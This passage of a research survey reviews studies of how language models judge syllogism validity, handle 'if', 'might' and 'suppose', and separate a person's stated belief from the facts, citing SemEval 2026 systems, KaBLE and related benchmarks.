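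Translation is the weak point of this approach. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, let five combinations of model and prompt vote, and used a prover only when the vote was three to two. The prover overruled the majority 30 times and was right 19 times. Used alone, the prover did badly because the language model sometimes mistranslated phrases such as "no humans that are not made of glass", which means that all humans are made of glass. Such a mistake usually makes a valid argument invalid but seldom makes an invalid one valid, so the prover rejected nearly half of the valid arguments.

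Training on arguments with little or no meaningful content also worked. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained small classifiers (models that output only labels) on thousands of computer-generated syllogisms, some about nonsense words. They got perfect scores on three of the four subtasks. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, replaced real nouns with placeholders in the training data for Qwen2.5-7B and reached 96.34 percent accuracy.

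The figures below are for judging English syllogisms. They come from different sets of arguments, so only systems from the same team are directly comparable. SemEval defines the content effect differently from Bertolazzi and colleagues and reports it on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Team | System | Accuracy | SemEval content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muhamad and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash alone | 98.43% | 2.13 |
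| Muhamad and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash with table of valid forms | 100% | 0 |
| Kartáč and colleagues | Qwen3-4B alone | 84.17% | 14.67 |
| Kartáč and colleagues | Qwen3-4B with prover | 95.83% | 2.28 |
| Akinfaderin and Diallo | Vote of five | 93.4% | 3.39 |
| Akinfaderin and Diallo | Vote of five, prover for close votes | 94.3% | 2.85 |
| Akinfaderin and Diallo | Prover for all arguments | 74.7% | 26.28 |
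| Shaikh and colleagues | Trained classifier | 100% | 0 |

Gemini 3 Flash made very few mistakes even without help, which suggests that short syllogisms are becoming too easy to reveal a content effect in capable models. Prior belief may still interfere in longer tasks. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise their conclusions when new evidence conflicts with the old, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. GPT-5.1's bias was nearly four times as large for rules that allow exceptions as for the simpler case where members of a category inherit its properties. Extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. However, these tests measured how models revise beliefs, not how they judge validity.

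### Problems with the ranking

SemEval ranked systems on the simplest subtask by

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Its content effect averages two kinds of gap in accuracy, ignoring which way each gap goes. One is the gap between plausible and implausible arguments of equal validity, as in Bertolazzi and colleagues' formula. The other is the gap between valid and invalid arguments of equal plausibility. A system that is too ready to answer "invalid" therefore gets a high content effect even if it takes no notice of content.

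Akinfaderin and Diallo's prover correctly classified 50.5 percent of the valid arguments with believable conclusions and 53.9 percent of those with unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, the figures were 98.0 and 97.2 percent. Bertolazzi and colleagues' formula gives a content effect of −0.021, which is practically none, whereas SemEval's measure gave 26.28.

The score is also extremely sensitive to individual errors when accuracy is nearly perfect. On the leaderboard that Muhamad and colleagues reproduce, a system with one error in 191 arguments scored 57.68, while another with four errors scored 95.81. The four errors must have been spread almost evenly across the four types of argument, leaving almost no gap between types.

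Kartáč and colleagues worked out how large a content effect to expect by chance. Suppose a system has the same true accuracy a on every type, with N arguments of each. Its measured accuracy on each type will still vary a little from luck, and since the formula ignores the sign of each gap, these variations cannot cancel out. The expected content effect is about

200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN)).

An unbiased model with 98 percent accuracy on 48 arguments of each type would be expected to get a content effect of 2.3 by chance, enough to bring its score down to about 45. Only four submissions to the simplest subtask had a content effect significantly above what an unbiased system would get in simulations. The formula for this chance effect also casts doubt on smaller comparisons. Akinfaderin and Diallo found that adding step-by-step reasoning to the worked examples in a prompt raised one model's content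 effect from 3.83 to 10.11. They tested 200 arguments, on which an unbiased model of similar accuracy would get 5 or 6 by chance.

Some of the answers that SemEval counted as correct are doubtful too. Kartáč and colleagues traced 10 of their system's 21 errors on 500 training examples to wrong labels. The organizers seem to have fixed such labels in the test set, but other problems remained. Muhamad and colleagues give this argument as an example of plausibility bias in Gemini 3 Flash: no bikes are cars, and every bike is a vehicle, so some vehicles are bikes. The model called it valid, while the official answer was "invalid". But if any bikes exist, which the competition's rules take for granted, the conclusion follows from the second premise alone, so Gemini's answer may have been logically correct. Kartáč and colleagues explain that an argument of the same form is logically valid but not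 a proper syllogism, because one category appears in all three statements.

### Validity judgments and endorsement

A system can judge validity perfectly without being able to report what an author believes. Shaikh and colleagues' classifiers can output only labels. The systems that replace categories with letters keep only an argument's form, so they discard any wording that shows how the author puts a claim forward. If such a system could handle the wage-subsidy argument, it would correctly find that the conclusion follows from the premises, but it would have removed the word "suppose" before checking validity.

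Conversely, a model might summarize the wage-subsidy argument faithfully but call it invalid, as a reader with belief bias might.

Syllogism tests cannot detect either combination, because they have no author whose views a model could misreport. All the premises are plain statements with the same status, and the prompt instructs the model to reason from them whether or not they are true. The model never has to distinguish premises that express the author's own view from premises that express an opponent's.

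If plausibility can push a model toward judging an argument valid, it may also push the model toward judging that the author believes a claim. Models would then more often mistake plausible suppositions for the author's beliefs, and more often fail to recognize that an author endorses an implausible claim. Bertolazzi and colleagues' method could help test this. Researchers could extract a direction for claims that a model attributes to the author, compare it with the plausibility direction, and check whether adding the plausibility direction makes the model credit authors with claims they only supposed.

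## Recognizing conditional and hypothetical wording

Syllogism tests use only plain statements, so they cannot show whether a model correctly interprets words such as "if", "might" and "suppose". For example, a text might begin "If the Zogloxians had fought for women's rights..." and be followed by the question "What did the Zogloxians fight for?" The text contains no claim that the Zogloxians, an invented people, fought for anything, and the words "had fought" suggest that they did not. The question presupposes that they fought for something, so a careful reader declines to answer it. Someone who answers "women's rights" has ignored the "if" and made an endorsement error.

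### An early test

Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, put questions like this to two versions of GPT-3.5 and to GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. The model read a one-sentence text and had to copy the shortest possible answer from it, or reply "None" if the text did not contain one. The researchers used six kinds of wording:

| Wording | Text | Correct answer |
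|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | The Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | Women's rights |
| Negation | The Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights. | None |
| Expression of doubt | It is unlikely that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | None |
| Modal verb | The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights. | None |
| If-clause | If the Zogloxians had fought for women's rights, ... | None |
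| Would-clause | If ..., the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights. | None |

There were 50 texts of each kind. The models answered almost perfectly after plain statements, and all except Mixtral also did well with "did not". Most did much worse with "unlikely", and every model did far worse with modal verbs and conditionals. The researchers examined the errors that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) made on the last five kinds of wording. In 94.64 percent of them, it answered as if the words modifying the claim were absent.

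This is consistent with the models treating statements as assertions by default. They seldom made the opposite mistake of answering "None" after a plain statement, but the comparison is not quite fair because a plain statement contains no "if" or "might" to mislead them.

The answer format may also have made the models look worse than they were. After "The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights", a sensible reply would be "possibly women's rights", but the instructions required the shortest possible answer in the words of the text. A model that understood "might" could therefore have replied "women's rights". This may be one reason why modal verbs were especially hard. It is a weaker explanation for the errors on if-clauses, which suggest that the Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights.

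### Why invent the Zogloxians?

Basmov and colleagues began with 50 simple facts in ChatGPT's built-in knowledge, for example that Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights. They made three versions of each. The supported version kept the fact. The contradicting version changed it, so that Wollstonecraft fought for immigrants' rights. The imaginary version replaced Wollstonecraft with the Zogloxians, about whom the model had no built-in knowledge.

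Only the imaginary version tests reading alone. A model that reads that Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights and answers "women's rights" may have taken the answer from the text or from memory. With the contradicting version, a model may understand the text and still not answer from it. GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 with one of its two prompts, scored below 70 percent on contradicting plain statements, although they were nearly perfect on imaginary ones. In 93 percent of the errors on contradicting texts, the model answered "None". In the other 7 percent, it answered from built-in knowledge, such as replying "The Euro" after reading that the Deutsche Mark is Germany's currency now.

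Answering "None" when a text conflicts with built-in knowledge lowers a model's score on plain statements but raises it on hypothetical ones, where "None" is correct. Given "Wollstonecraft might have fought for immigrants' rights" and asked what she fought for, a model may answer "None" because of the "might" or only because the claim is false. In the second case it is right for the wrong reason, and would probably miss the "might" in a sentence about the imaginary Zogloxians. Most models did score higher on hypotheticals that contradict built-in knowledge than on imaginary ones. LLaMA 2 did not, because it more often answered from built-in knowledge instead of answering "None".

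The models scored lowest on hypotheticals in the supported version. They were more likely to report a claim qualified by "might" or "if" as fact when it agreed with their built-in knowledge. This supports the suspicion that plausibility affects which claims a model interprets an author as asserting, as well as which arguments it judges valid. LLaMA 2, Mixtral, and GPT-4 with its better prompt had seemed immune because they ignored their built-in knowledge when the text was a plain statement, but that knowledge did affect their answers when the text was a hypothetical.

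However, invented names can themselves lower accuracy. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about the introduction of each of 100 Wikipedia articles. They then made ten versions of each introduction with invented people, places, dates and numbers, keeping the structure of the text and the reasoning that each question required. All nine models did worse on the invented versions. On reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the nine, accuracy across all questions fell from 95.67 to 92.30 percent.

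The models' wrong answers to reasoning questions about invented texts matched the real-world answer only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of the time, so the models were not simply repeating the original facts. Unfamiliar material seems to make reading slightly harder in some other way, so a test with invented names may understate how well a model reads about familiar things. This matters less for the ability to decline to answer. On questions that the text did not answer, Tighidet and colleagues found no consistent difference between real and invented versions, only a weak hint that models declined more readily when the names were invented.

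They also tried replacing only some of the details with invented ones. Accuracy was lowest when about half were invented, and partly recovered when all of them were. Hypothetical arguments usually mix real and invented details, because an author who writes "suppose France had abolished wage subsidies in 2010" changes one fact about a real country and leaves the rest alone. A model that accurately interprets arguments about invented peoples may therefore still misread hypothetical arguments about real countries.

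### Can better prompts help?

Basmov and colleagues tried three ways of improving the results. The simplest, telling the model to ignore its own knowledge and answer only from the text, helped most models. They then added a second step, which asked the model whether the text contained evidence for the answer it had just given, and changed the answer to "None" if the model replied no. This usually improved the results further, which suggests that the models could sometimes detect missing evidence but did not check for it unless prompted.

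The third approach combined the instruction with "Let's think step by step". This had worked better than the instruction alone for every model on 100 ordinary reading questions, but on the hypothetical texts it helped some models and harmed others. None of the three approaches removed the performance gap between hypothetical wording and plain statements.

Newer models reason at length before they answer, which should help them notice an "if", but the training that teaches them to do so may also make them more likely to attempt an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that they should have declined, including some with false presuppositions. Training for reasoning made models worse at declining, by 24 percent on average, even in mathematics and science. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

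### Nineteen ways to put a claim

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, July 2026) covers a much wider range of wording. The researchers replaced each of 3,462 facts with a false claim, such as "London is the capital of France", and expressed every false claim in 19 ways, which gave 65,778 short texts. They tested 18 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Half were base models, which are trained only to continue text, and half were also trained to follow instructions. The researchers left two models out of the analysis because those models had learned too few of the original facts.

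After each text, the model answered two questions, for example "Is London the capital of France?" and "Is Paris the capital of France?" If it said yes to London and no to Paris, it had followed the text. If it gave the opposite answers, it had kept to its built-in knowledge. The researchers ignored other combinations and calculated

context-following rate = followed text / (followed text + kept to built-in knowledge).

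They then ranked the 19 types by this rate for each model, averaged the ranks over 16 models, and checked which averages differed from what random ranking would produce. In the table, "more" means that models followed the text significantly more often after this type of wording than random ranking would predict, and "less" means significantly less often.

| Type | Example | Followed the text |
|---|---|---|
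| Child-directed | Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London. | More |
| Command | Remember that London is the capital of France. | More |
| Formal | The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London. | More |
| Authority | According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London. | More |
| Supposition | Suppose London is the capital of France. | More |
| Emotional appeal | Just accept the truth that London is the capital of France! | More |
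| Plain statement | The capital of France is London. | No clear difference |
| Background information | Did the Queen cheer because London is the capital of France? | No clear difference |
| Conditional | If Berlin is the capital of Germany, then London is the capital of France. | No clear difference |
| Hearsay | I've heard that London is the capital of France. | No clear difference |
| Strong certainty | The capital of France is definitely London. | No clear difference |
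| Informal | London's totally France's capital, duh. | No clear difference |
| Poetic | ... the capital of France is none other than London. | No clear difference |
| Social media | London. France's capital. Mind blown. | No clear difference |
| Sarcasm | Oh sure, everyone knows London is the capital of France. | No clear difference |
| Counterfactual | If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France. | Less |
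| Belief report | My brother believes the capital of France is London. | Less |
| Weak certainty | The capital of France might be London. | Less |
| Question | Isn't London the capital of France? | Less |

Wording clearly affects these models, since the facts were the same for every type of wording. The effect partly matches what the speaker endorses. Models were less inclined to accept that London is the capital when the speaker said "might", reported a brother's belief or used a counterfactual, none of which asserts the claim. But hearsay does not commit the speaker to the claim either, and a sarcastic speaker means the opposite. Neither type ranked reliably lower than average.

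Models followed suppositions more than most other types, but this may be correct rather than a failure to notice the word "suppose". A speaker who says "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then asks "Is London the capital of France?" could be asking about the imagined situation, where the answer is yes, or about the real world. By contrast, a counterfactual describes what would be true if Berlin were not Germany's capital, without inviting the listener to pretend that it isn't. To find out whether a model had mistaken a supposition for an assertion, the researchers would have needed to ask it what the speaker believes.

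The table's example of a conditional also differs from the Zogloxian ones because its if-clause is true, which every model with some knowledge of geography can identify. The speaker is therefore committed to the claim about London, and a model that follows the text has not misinterpreted what the speaker said.

All the claims in the study contradict what the models learned in training, so a model could again give the right answer for the wrong reason. A model that rejects London after a counterfactual may have interpreted "would be" correctly, or it may have reacted to the second falsehood in the sentence, about Berlin. Repeating the test with invented countries would help separate these explanations.

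In the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models followed the text less. Instruction training usually had the same effect, although the instruction-trained version of Qwen3-8B followed the text 18.1 percent more than the base version. In several families, the gaps between broad kinds of wording, such as the source of a claim and the speaker's certainty, also grew with model size. This would make sense if larger models paid more attention to how a speaker words a claim. The largest model in the study is much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so extrapolating from this trend is risky.

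### What follows from "if", "might" and "must"

Noticing an "if" helps only if the reader knows what follows from it. In *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) tested 29 models on single inferences. For example, they asked whether "Alex did not finish the race" follows from "If Alex finished the race, then Chris finished the race" and "Chris did not finish the race", which it does. To keep models from relying on prior knowledge, the researchers also wrote versions with nonsense words such as "flugel" and "blimmed", and models responded to these much as they did to the ordinary ones.

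On inferences that logicians agree about, the best model got 89.5 percent right when it answered immediately, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Chain of thought improved the scores of all 29 models, some by more than 20 points. But nearly all of them accepted a basic fallacy about "might". They inferred that if the keys might be upstairs and might be downstairs, they might be in both places at once.

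Many models also gave different answers to two wordings of the same premise. The first premise was that if Mary was at the wedding, Sue must have been there. The models concluded that Mary was absent when the next premise was "It's not the case that Sue must have been at the wedding", but not when it was "Sue might not have been there". The same models accepted that "might not" implies "not must", so their answers were inconsistent. They had probably learned a pattern for "if" and "not" and applied it wherever the wording matched.

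Retests on newer models give mixed results. Andrieu and Sileo (2026), in *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, gave models formal rules for necessity and possibility and asked whether an inference holds under them. If "necessary" means "true in every possible situation", whatever is necessary is true, but if it means "required by law", it may not be. Because the answer depends on the rules, the test repeated the same inference under different rules with opposite correct answers. When models answered directly, four of five did worse than a method that looks only at the rules and ignores the inference. With reasoning mode on, DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 4.4 to 88.1 percent on the same prompts. For this kind of task, much of the weakness that earlier tests found may come from making models answer too quickly.

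*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) examined inferences with "probably" and found that models' yes-or-no judgments changed with the question, even when the inference stayed the same. In *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) used short stories to test whether models choose suitable expressions of certainty and doubt, and found the models' performance limited and unreliable.

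*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison with people, concerns the word "if". It tested 25 models in late 2025, along with 313 speakers of Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one item, Mary had said "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€", and the lawn has not been mowed. The question was whether, based on what Mary says, it is true that Paul got the money. More than 88 percent of people's answers were no, because they took "if" to mean "only if". In another item, John is not hungry, and Mary says "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven". In 57 percent of their answers, people said that there was pizza in the oven, since John's appetite doesn't affect what is in it.

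The researchers counted "no" as correct for the lawn and "yes" for the pizza. Many strong models failed by this standard, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 11 percent of the items like the lawn and 3 percent of those like the pizza. It can't have given the same yes-or-no answer every time, because that would have earned it a perfect score on one kind of item. Most likely it replied that Mary's words do not settle the question. That answer is defensible for the lawn, since Mary never said what would happen if Paul did not mow it, and the Zogloxian questions required the same caution.

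Another group of models, including Llama 3.3 and Grok 4 Fast, read every "if" as "only if". Llama 3.3 gave the expected answer on 97 percent of the items like the lawn but only 17 percent of those like the pizza. Most people would understand Mary to be asserting that there is pizza and mentioning hunger only to explain why she brings it up. A model that treats the pizza as conditional therefore misses an endorsement, and one that concludes there is no pizza takes her to mean the opposite of what she said. To interpret such sentences correctly, a reader has to work out why the speaker used "if".

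## Keeping a person's belief apart from the truth

Authors sometimes endorse false claims. Even if the wage-subsidy argument rests on a misreading of the employment figures, a faithful summary has to include its claim that regions which ended their subsidies did not lose jobs. A reader who reports a position therefore has to set aside their own view of whether it is right.

Researchers have tested whether language models can separate a person's belief from the truth, using very short texts. One sentence states a belief and the next is a question about it, so the model doesn't have to search for the belief. Many models still answer incorrectly when the belief is false.

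### The KaBLE benchmark

Suppose someone tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10 percent of their brains, and then asks what fraction they believe humans use. The correct answer to that question is 10 percent. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), the data scientist James Zou says that the model instead responds with a request for more context and an explanation that the idea is a myth.

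In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models on KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a set of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. One task asks "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where X is one of 500 true or 500 false statements. The correct answer is always yes. On average, the models confirmed 92.1 percent of the true beliefs but only 54.4 percent of the false ones. When a false belief belonged to someone else ("Mary believes that..."), they confirmed about 80.7 percent.

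The published version of the study covers 24 models. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release about it, gives separate averages for models from before GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, and for GPT-4o and later models:

| Measure | Before GPT-4o | GPT-4o and later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
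| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop from true to false beliefs, first person ("I believe...") | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop from true to false beliefs, third person ("Mary believes...") | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models were much better at recognizing false statements, and they reported Mary's false beliefs almost as reliably as her true ones. But they were hardly better at acknowledging the user's false beliefs. According to Zou, models that reason at length before answering have the same trouble.

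Part of the difference may arise because the first-person question is unusual. People rarely ask someone else what they themselves believe, so a model may interpret "Do I believe that X?" as "Am I right to believe that X?" A question about what Mary believes is ordinary and does not invite this interpretation.

### Eighteen ways to state a belief

KaBLE states beliefs only with the verb "believe". In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families on the same 1,000 statements, using 18 expressions. A typical question was "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?", and the correct answer was again always yes. They defined the gap as accuracy on true claims minus accuracy on false ones.

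Averaged over the ten models, the gap was 28 points for "believe", 49 for "am certain" and 50 for "vaguely remember". For "seriously doubt" it was −14 points, meaning models confirmed the doubt more often when the claim was false.

The result for "vaguely remember" may exaggerate the problem. In ordinary English, people can remember that something happened only if it did happen, so a model's "no" after a false claim could result from the meaning of "remember". That explanation does not apply to "am certain", because people can be certain of false things. Numerical statements of confidence show a similar pattern. When users said they were between 0 and 80 percent confident, the five largest models scored at least 73 percent on both true and false claims. At 100 percent confidence, their accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points, depending on the model, while accuracy on true claims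 barely changed.

The gap varied widely between models. With "believe", it was 3 points for Gemma 3 27B and 7 for Llama 3.3 70B, but 61 for Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, which is newer than either. Changing the position of "Yes" among the answer options made little difference, so a preference for the first option does not explain the gaps.

### Checking the fact instead of reporting the belief

Nguyen and Salim argue that models check whether a claim is true when asked whether the user believes it. In one of their examples, the user supposes that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B pointed out that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, concluded that the statement was false, and answered "no".

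A model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sorted 9,000 of the models' written explanations by their main strategy and labeled 42.9 percent as fact-checking. When the claim was false, fact-checking explanations ended in the correct answer 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 75.8 percent for the rest. This correlation may not be causal, because some questions may both prompt fact-checking and be harder for other reasons.

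To test for a causal effect, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that required, allowed or forbade fact-checking. The table shows accuracy on false claims, averaged over the ten models.

| Expression | No instruction | Required | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
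| Am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

Forbidding fact-checking helped with every expression. Most of the improvement seems to come from the ban itself rather than from the accompanying reminder that the question concerned the user's stated belief. The instruction that allowed fact-checking contained the same reminder, but it raised accuracy by only 8.5 points for the four verbs in the first row, compared with 32.4 points for the instruction that forbade it.

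With the verb "believe", Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B went from 33 to 96 percent on false claims once the instruction forbade checking. A single sentence is unlikely to teach a model a new skill, so Qwen must already have been able to report false beliefs. This counts against Zou's explanation in the Stanford interview that models lack a complete and consistent picture of the user. At least for this model, the errors came mostly from answering the wrong question. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, improved from 25 to only 66 percent, so it may also lack some of the ability to report false beliefs. For the verbs in the first row, a gap of about 14 points remained between true and false claims, down from 38.

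The results for "seriously doubt" complicate the diagnosis. A model that judges whether the user is right will confirm doubts about false claims and reject doubts about true ones, which would produce the negative gap. But then an instruction to check the facts should have made models confirm more doubts about false claims, and it made them confirm fewer. Some models may instead have answered "no" simply because the claim was false. With "believe", both mistakes give the same answer, so only the expressions of doubt can distinguish them.

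### Does attention to the claim cause the error?

Nguyen and Salim also measured how much attention the models gave the claim just before they began to answer. Attention is the weight a model gives each earlier word as it processes a new one, and it determines how much that earlier word influences the result. When the claim was false, all ten models gave it more attention before wrong answers than before right ones, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. In Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, the claim received 7.1 percent of the attention before wrong answers and 3.8 percent before right ones. Differences in claim length did not explain this.

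They then reduced the attention directly. Each weight is proportional to e^s, where s is a score that the model computes for the earlier word. While the model wrote its answer, the researchers added a negative number α to the score of every word in the claim:

s′ = s + α

With α = −2, this multiplies the claim's weight relative to other words by e^−2, or about 0.14.

In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59 to 71 percent. The change might just have made the model more likely to answer "yes", so the researchers repeated it with the question "Is it true that X?", where the correct answer for a false claim is "no". Accuracy on that question fell only from 83 to 80 percent, so a general tendency to answer "yes" explains little of the improvement.

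None of the other nine models clearly improved. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B had little room to improve because they already scored 97.4 percent on true and false beliefs combined. But Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B did not improve despite scoring only 64.7 percent, even though its attention differed more between right and wrong answers than any other model's. In that model, the extra attention may result from fact-checking rather than cause it. The intervention may also have been too weak, because it did not change how the model processed the question, and information about the claim could still have reached the answer through other words.

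### When "someone said" it

A report presents a claim without the writer's endorsement, so it should usually persuade a reader less than a plain statement. A recent study tested whether this holds for language models and measured the size of the difference.

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short description of a scene and asked for the probability that a further statement about it was true. The models then estimated the probability again with one new piece of information, which human writers wrote to strengthen or weaken the case for the statement. For example, wet ground and people with umbrellas suggest rain, but a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The prompt introduced the new information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

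If p₀ is the original probability, and p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities after strengthening and weakening information, the average movement in the intended direction is

s = ½ [(p₊ − p₀) + (p₀ − p₋)] = ½ (p₊ − p₋).

Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a model run in a particular way. Information presented as fact moved the estimates by 16.1 to 28.9 points. Adding "someone said that" significantly reduced the movement in 13 configurations, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b, where the reduction was 0.9 points, and Qwen3.5-4B, whose estimates moved slightly more with the phrase than without it.

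Most models therefore responded to the frame to some extent, but it is hard to tell whether they discounted reports by the right amount. If a reader thinks a report is true with probability r, and would keep the original estimate if it were false, the reader's estimate should move r times as far as it would for a known fact. Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved 22.0 points after facts and about 18.9 after reports, as if r were 0.86. That might be reasonable if the source were an honest eyewitness and far too trusting if it were a gossip, but the prompt identified the source only as "someone". Jhang also had no human estimates for comparison, since the people who wrote the new information had recorded only its direction.

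Some answers went beyond discounting the report and moved in the wrong direction. One scene showed two college football players, and the new information was that the players were all 10 years old. This lowered Gemma 4 26B's estimate from 80 percent to 0 when it was presented as fact, but raised it to 100 percent when it was presented as something someone said, apparently because the model rejected the report as absurd. Jhang compared the effects of facts and reports for seven of the configurations, and in all seven, estimates moved in the wrong direction more often after reports. In Claude Sonnet 5.5, for instance, this happened 12.5 percent of the time after reports and 7.9 percent of the time after facts.

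Jhang suggests that "someone said" may hint that the speaker doubts the claim. The verb "thinks" can have a similar effect. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to John after "John thinks..." than after a description of where John looks. But part of the increase in Jhang's study could be noise. The models' estimates varied when the same question was repeated, and if reports move an estimate less, random variation will more often push it past its starting point.

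### Saying "p, but I don't believe it"

An author who asserts a claim normally implies that they believe it. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that this makes some sentences absurd even though they could be true. It could be raining without Robin believing it, but Robin can't sensibly say, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The absurdity comes from asserting the sentence, because Robin could sensibly suppose the same thing for the sake of argument.

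Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used Moore's paradox to test whether models connect assertion with belief. They asked 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, whether 200 Moore-paradox sentences made sense. Nearly all the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do.

The researchers then put Robin in a classroom. A teacher asks students to read out the sentence on their worksheet and add a comment, and Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The remark makes sense here because Robin is reading out the first half, not asserting it. When the models reasoned before answering, this context raised their acceptance of the sentence by 53 points, compared with 6 for ordinary sentences. In the same classroom, the researchers also tested "It's my turn, but I don't believe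 that", where the first half did not come from the worksheet. Acceptance of this sentence fell by 4 points. The models apparently distinguished the words Robin was reading from those Robin was asserting, and did not simply accept such sentences more readily in a classroom.

This is close to recognizing endorsement, but the models may have done it by recalling a famous puzzle. Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations that differed in the facts, Robin's evidence, Robin's beliefs and what Robin was doing. The models rated what Robin would be likely to say in each situation and, separately, which situations Robin might be in, given that Robin had said a particular sentence. A model that interprets speakers by imagining what it would say in their place should give matching answers on the two tasks.

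In one situation, strong evidence showed that a glass walkway was safe, but a feeling made Robin believe it wasn't. Most models predicted that Robin would say it was not safe, which suggests that they expect people to assert what they believe, even against the evidence. They therefore ruled out Robin saying, "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe that it is." Yet when given this sentence as something Robin had said, the same models judged that Robin might well be in that situation. Of the situations in which a model predicted that Robin would never say the sentence, it still judged 27 to 58 percent possible when given the sentence, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, the range was 2 to 34 percent.

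The models' written reasoning suggests that they were recalling a rule. When the sentence appeared without context, 70 percent of the explanations cited Moore's paradox or the principle that sincere assertion implies belief, and then rejected the sentence. None used Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what Robin could assert. This evidence is not conclusive, because written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. If the models do depend on a rule about a well-known puzzle, they may do worse with ordinary concessions and refutations, which have no such puzzle to recall.

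### From one sentence to a long text

An author is usually a third person to the model, like Mary, and newer models report third-person beliefs almost equally well whether those beliefs are true or false. Models may therefore misreport published authors less often than the large first-person gap suggests. That gap is more relevant to people who ask a model to summarize their own drafts. Essays also often say "I believe", and none of these studies shows whether a model treats the "I" in a pasted essay as the user or as someone else.

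KaBLE's belief-confirmation task can also detect only one of the two errors that matter for authors. Because the correct answer is always yes, the task can detect when a model fails to acknowledge a stated belief, but not when it attributes a belief the speaker hasn't expressed. A model that attributed every claim to every speaker would get a perfect score. Fact-checking could cause the second error too. If an author writes "Suppose X" and X happens to be true, a model that checks X may report that the author believes it. KaBLE's true statements can't expose this mistake, since "yes" is correct whether the model considers the belief or the fact. An equivalent test for authors would need true claims that the author does not endorse.

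The statements in these tests are also clearly true or false, whereas most arguments worth summarizing concern disputed questions. A model can recall who called the First Crusade more easily than it can determine whether wage subsidies raise employment. On such disputed questions, it might check the author's claims less and report them more faithfully, or a bias toward one answer might affect the summary in ways that are harder to notice.

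Long texts add difficulties that one-sentence tests leave out. The author's position may depend on a concession in one paragraph and a conclusion several pages later, and the same claim may appear first as an opponent's view and then as the author's own. Nguyen and Salim placed no other text between the belief and the question, and did not test whether the ban on fact-checking keeps working over a longer conversation. They also warn that such a ban could suppress corrections that users need. Someone who asks what an author believes may also want to know whether the author is right, and a model can answer both questions separately.

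## Summaries: what happens to conditions, hedges and scope

A summary leaves out most of a text, and the words that show how firmly and how broadly an author makes a claim are among the easiest to drop. For example, a model could shorten "In the two regions we studied, wage subsidies may have raised employment among workers under 25" to "Wage subsidies raise employment". The short version keeps the part most people want to know, but it loses "may", a hedge that weakens the claim, along with the two regions, the age group and the past tense. A claim about some workers in two places has become a claim about workers in general.

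### Why summaries lose qualifying words

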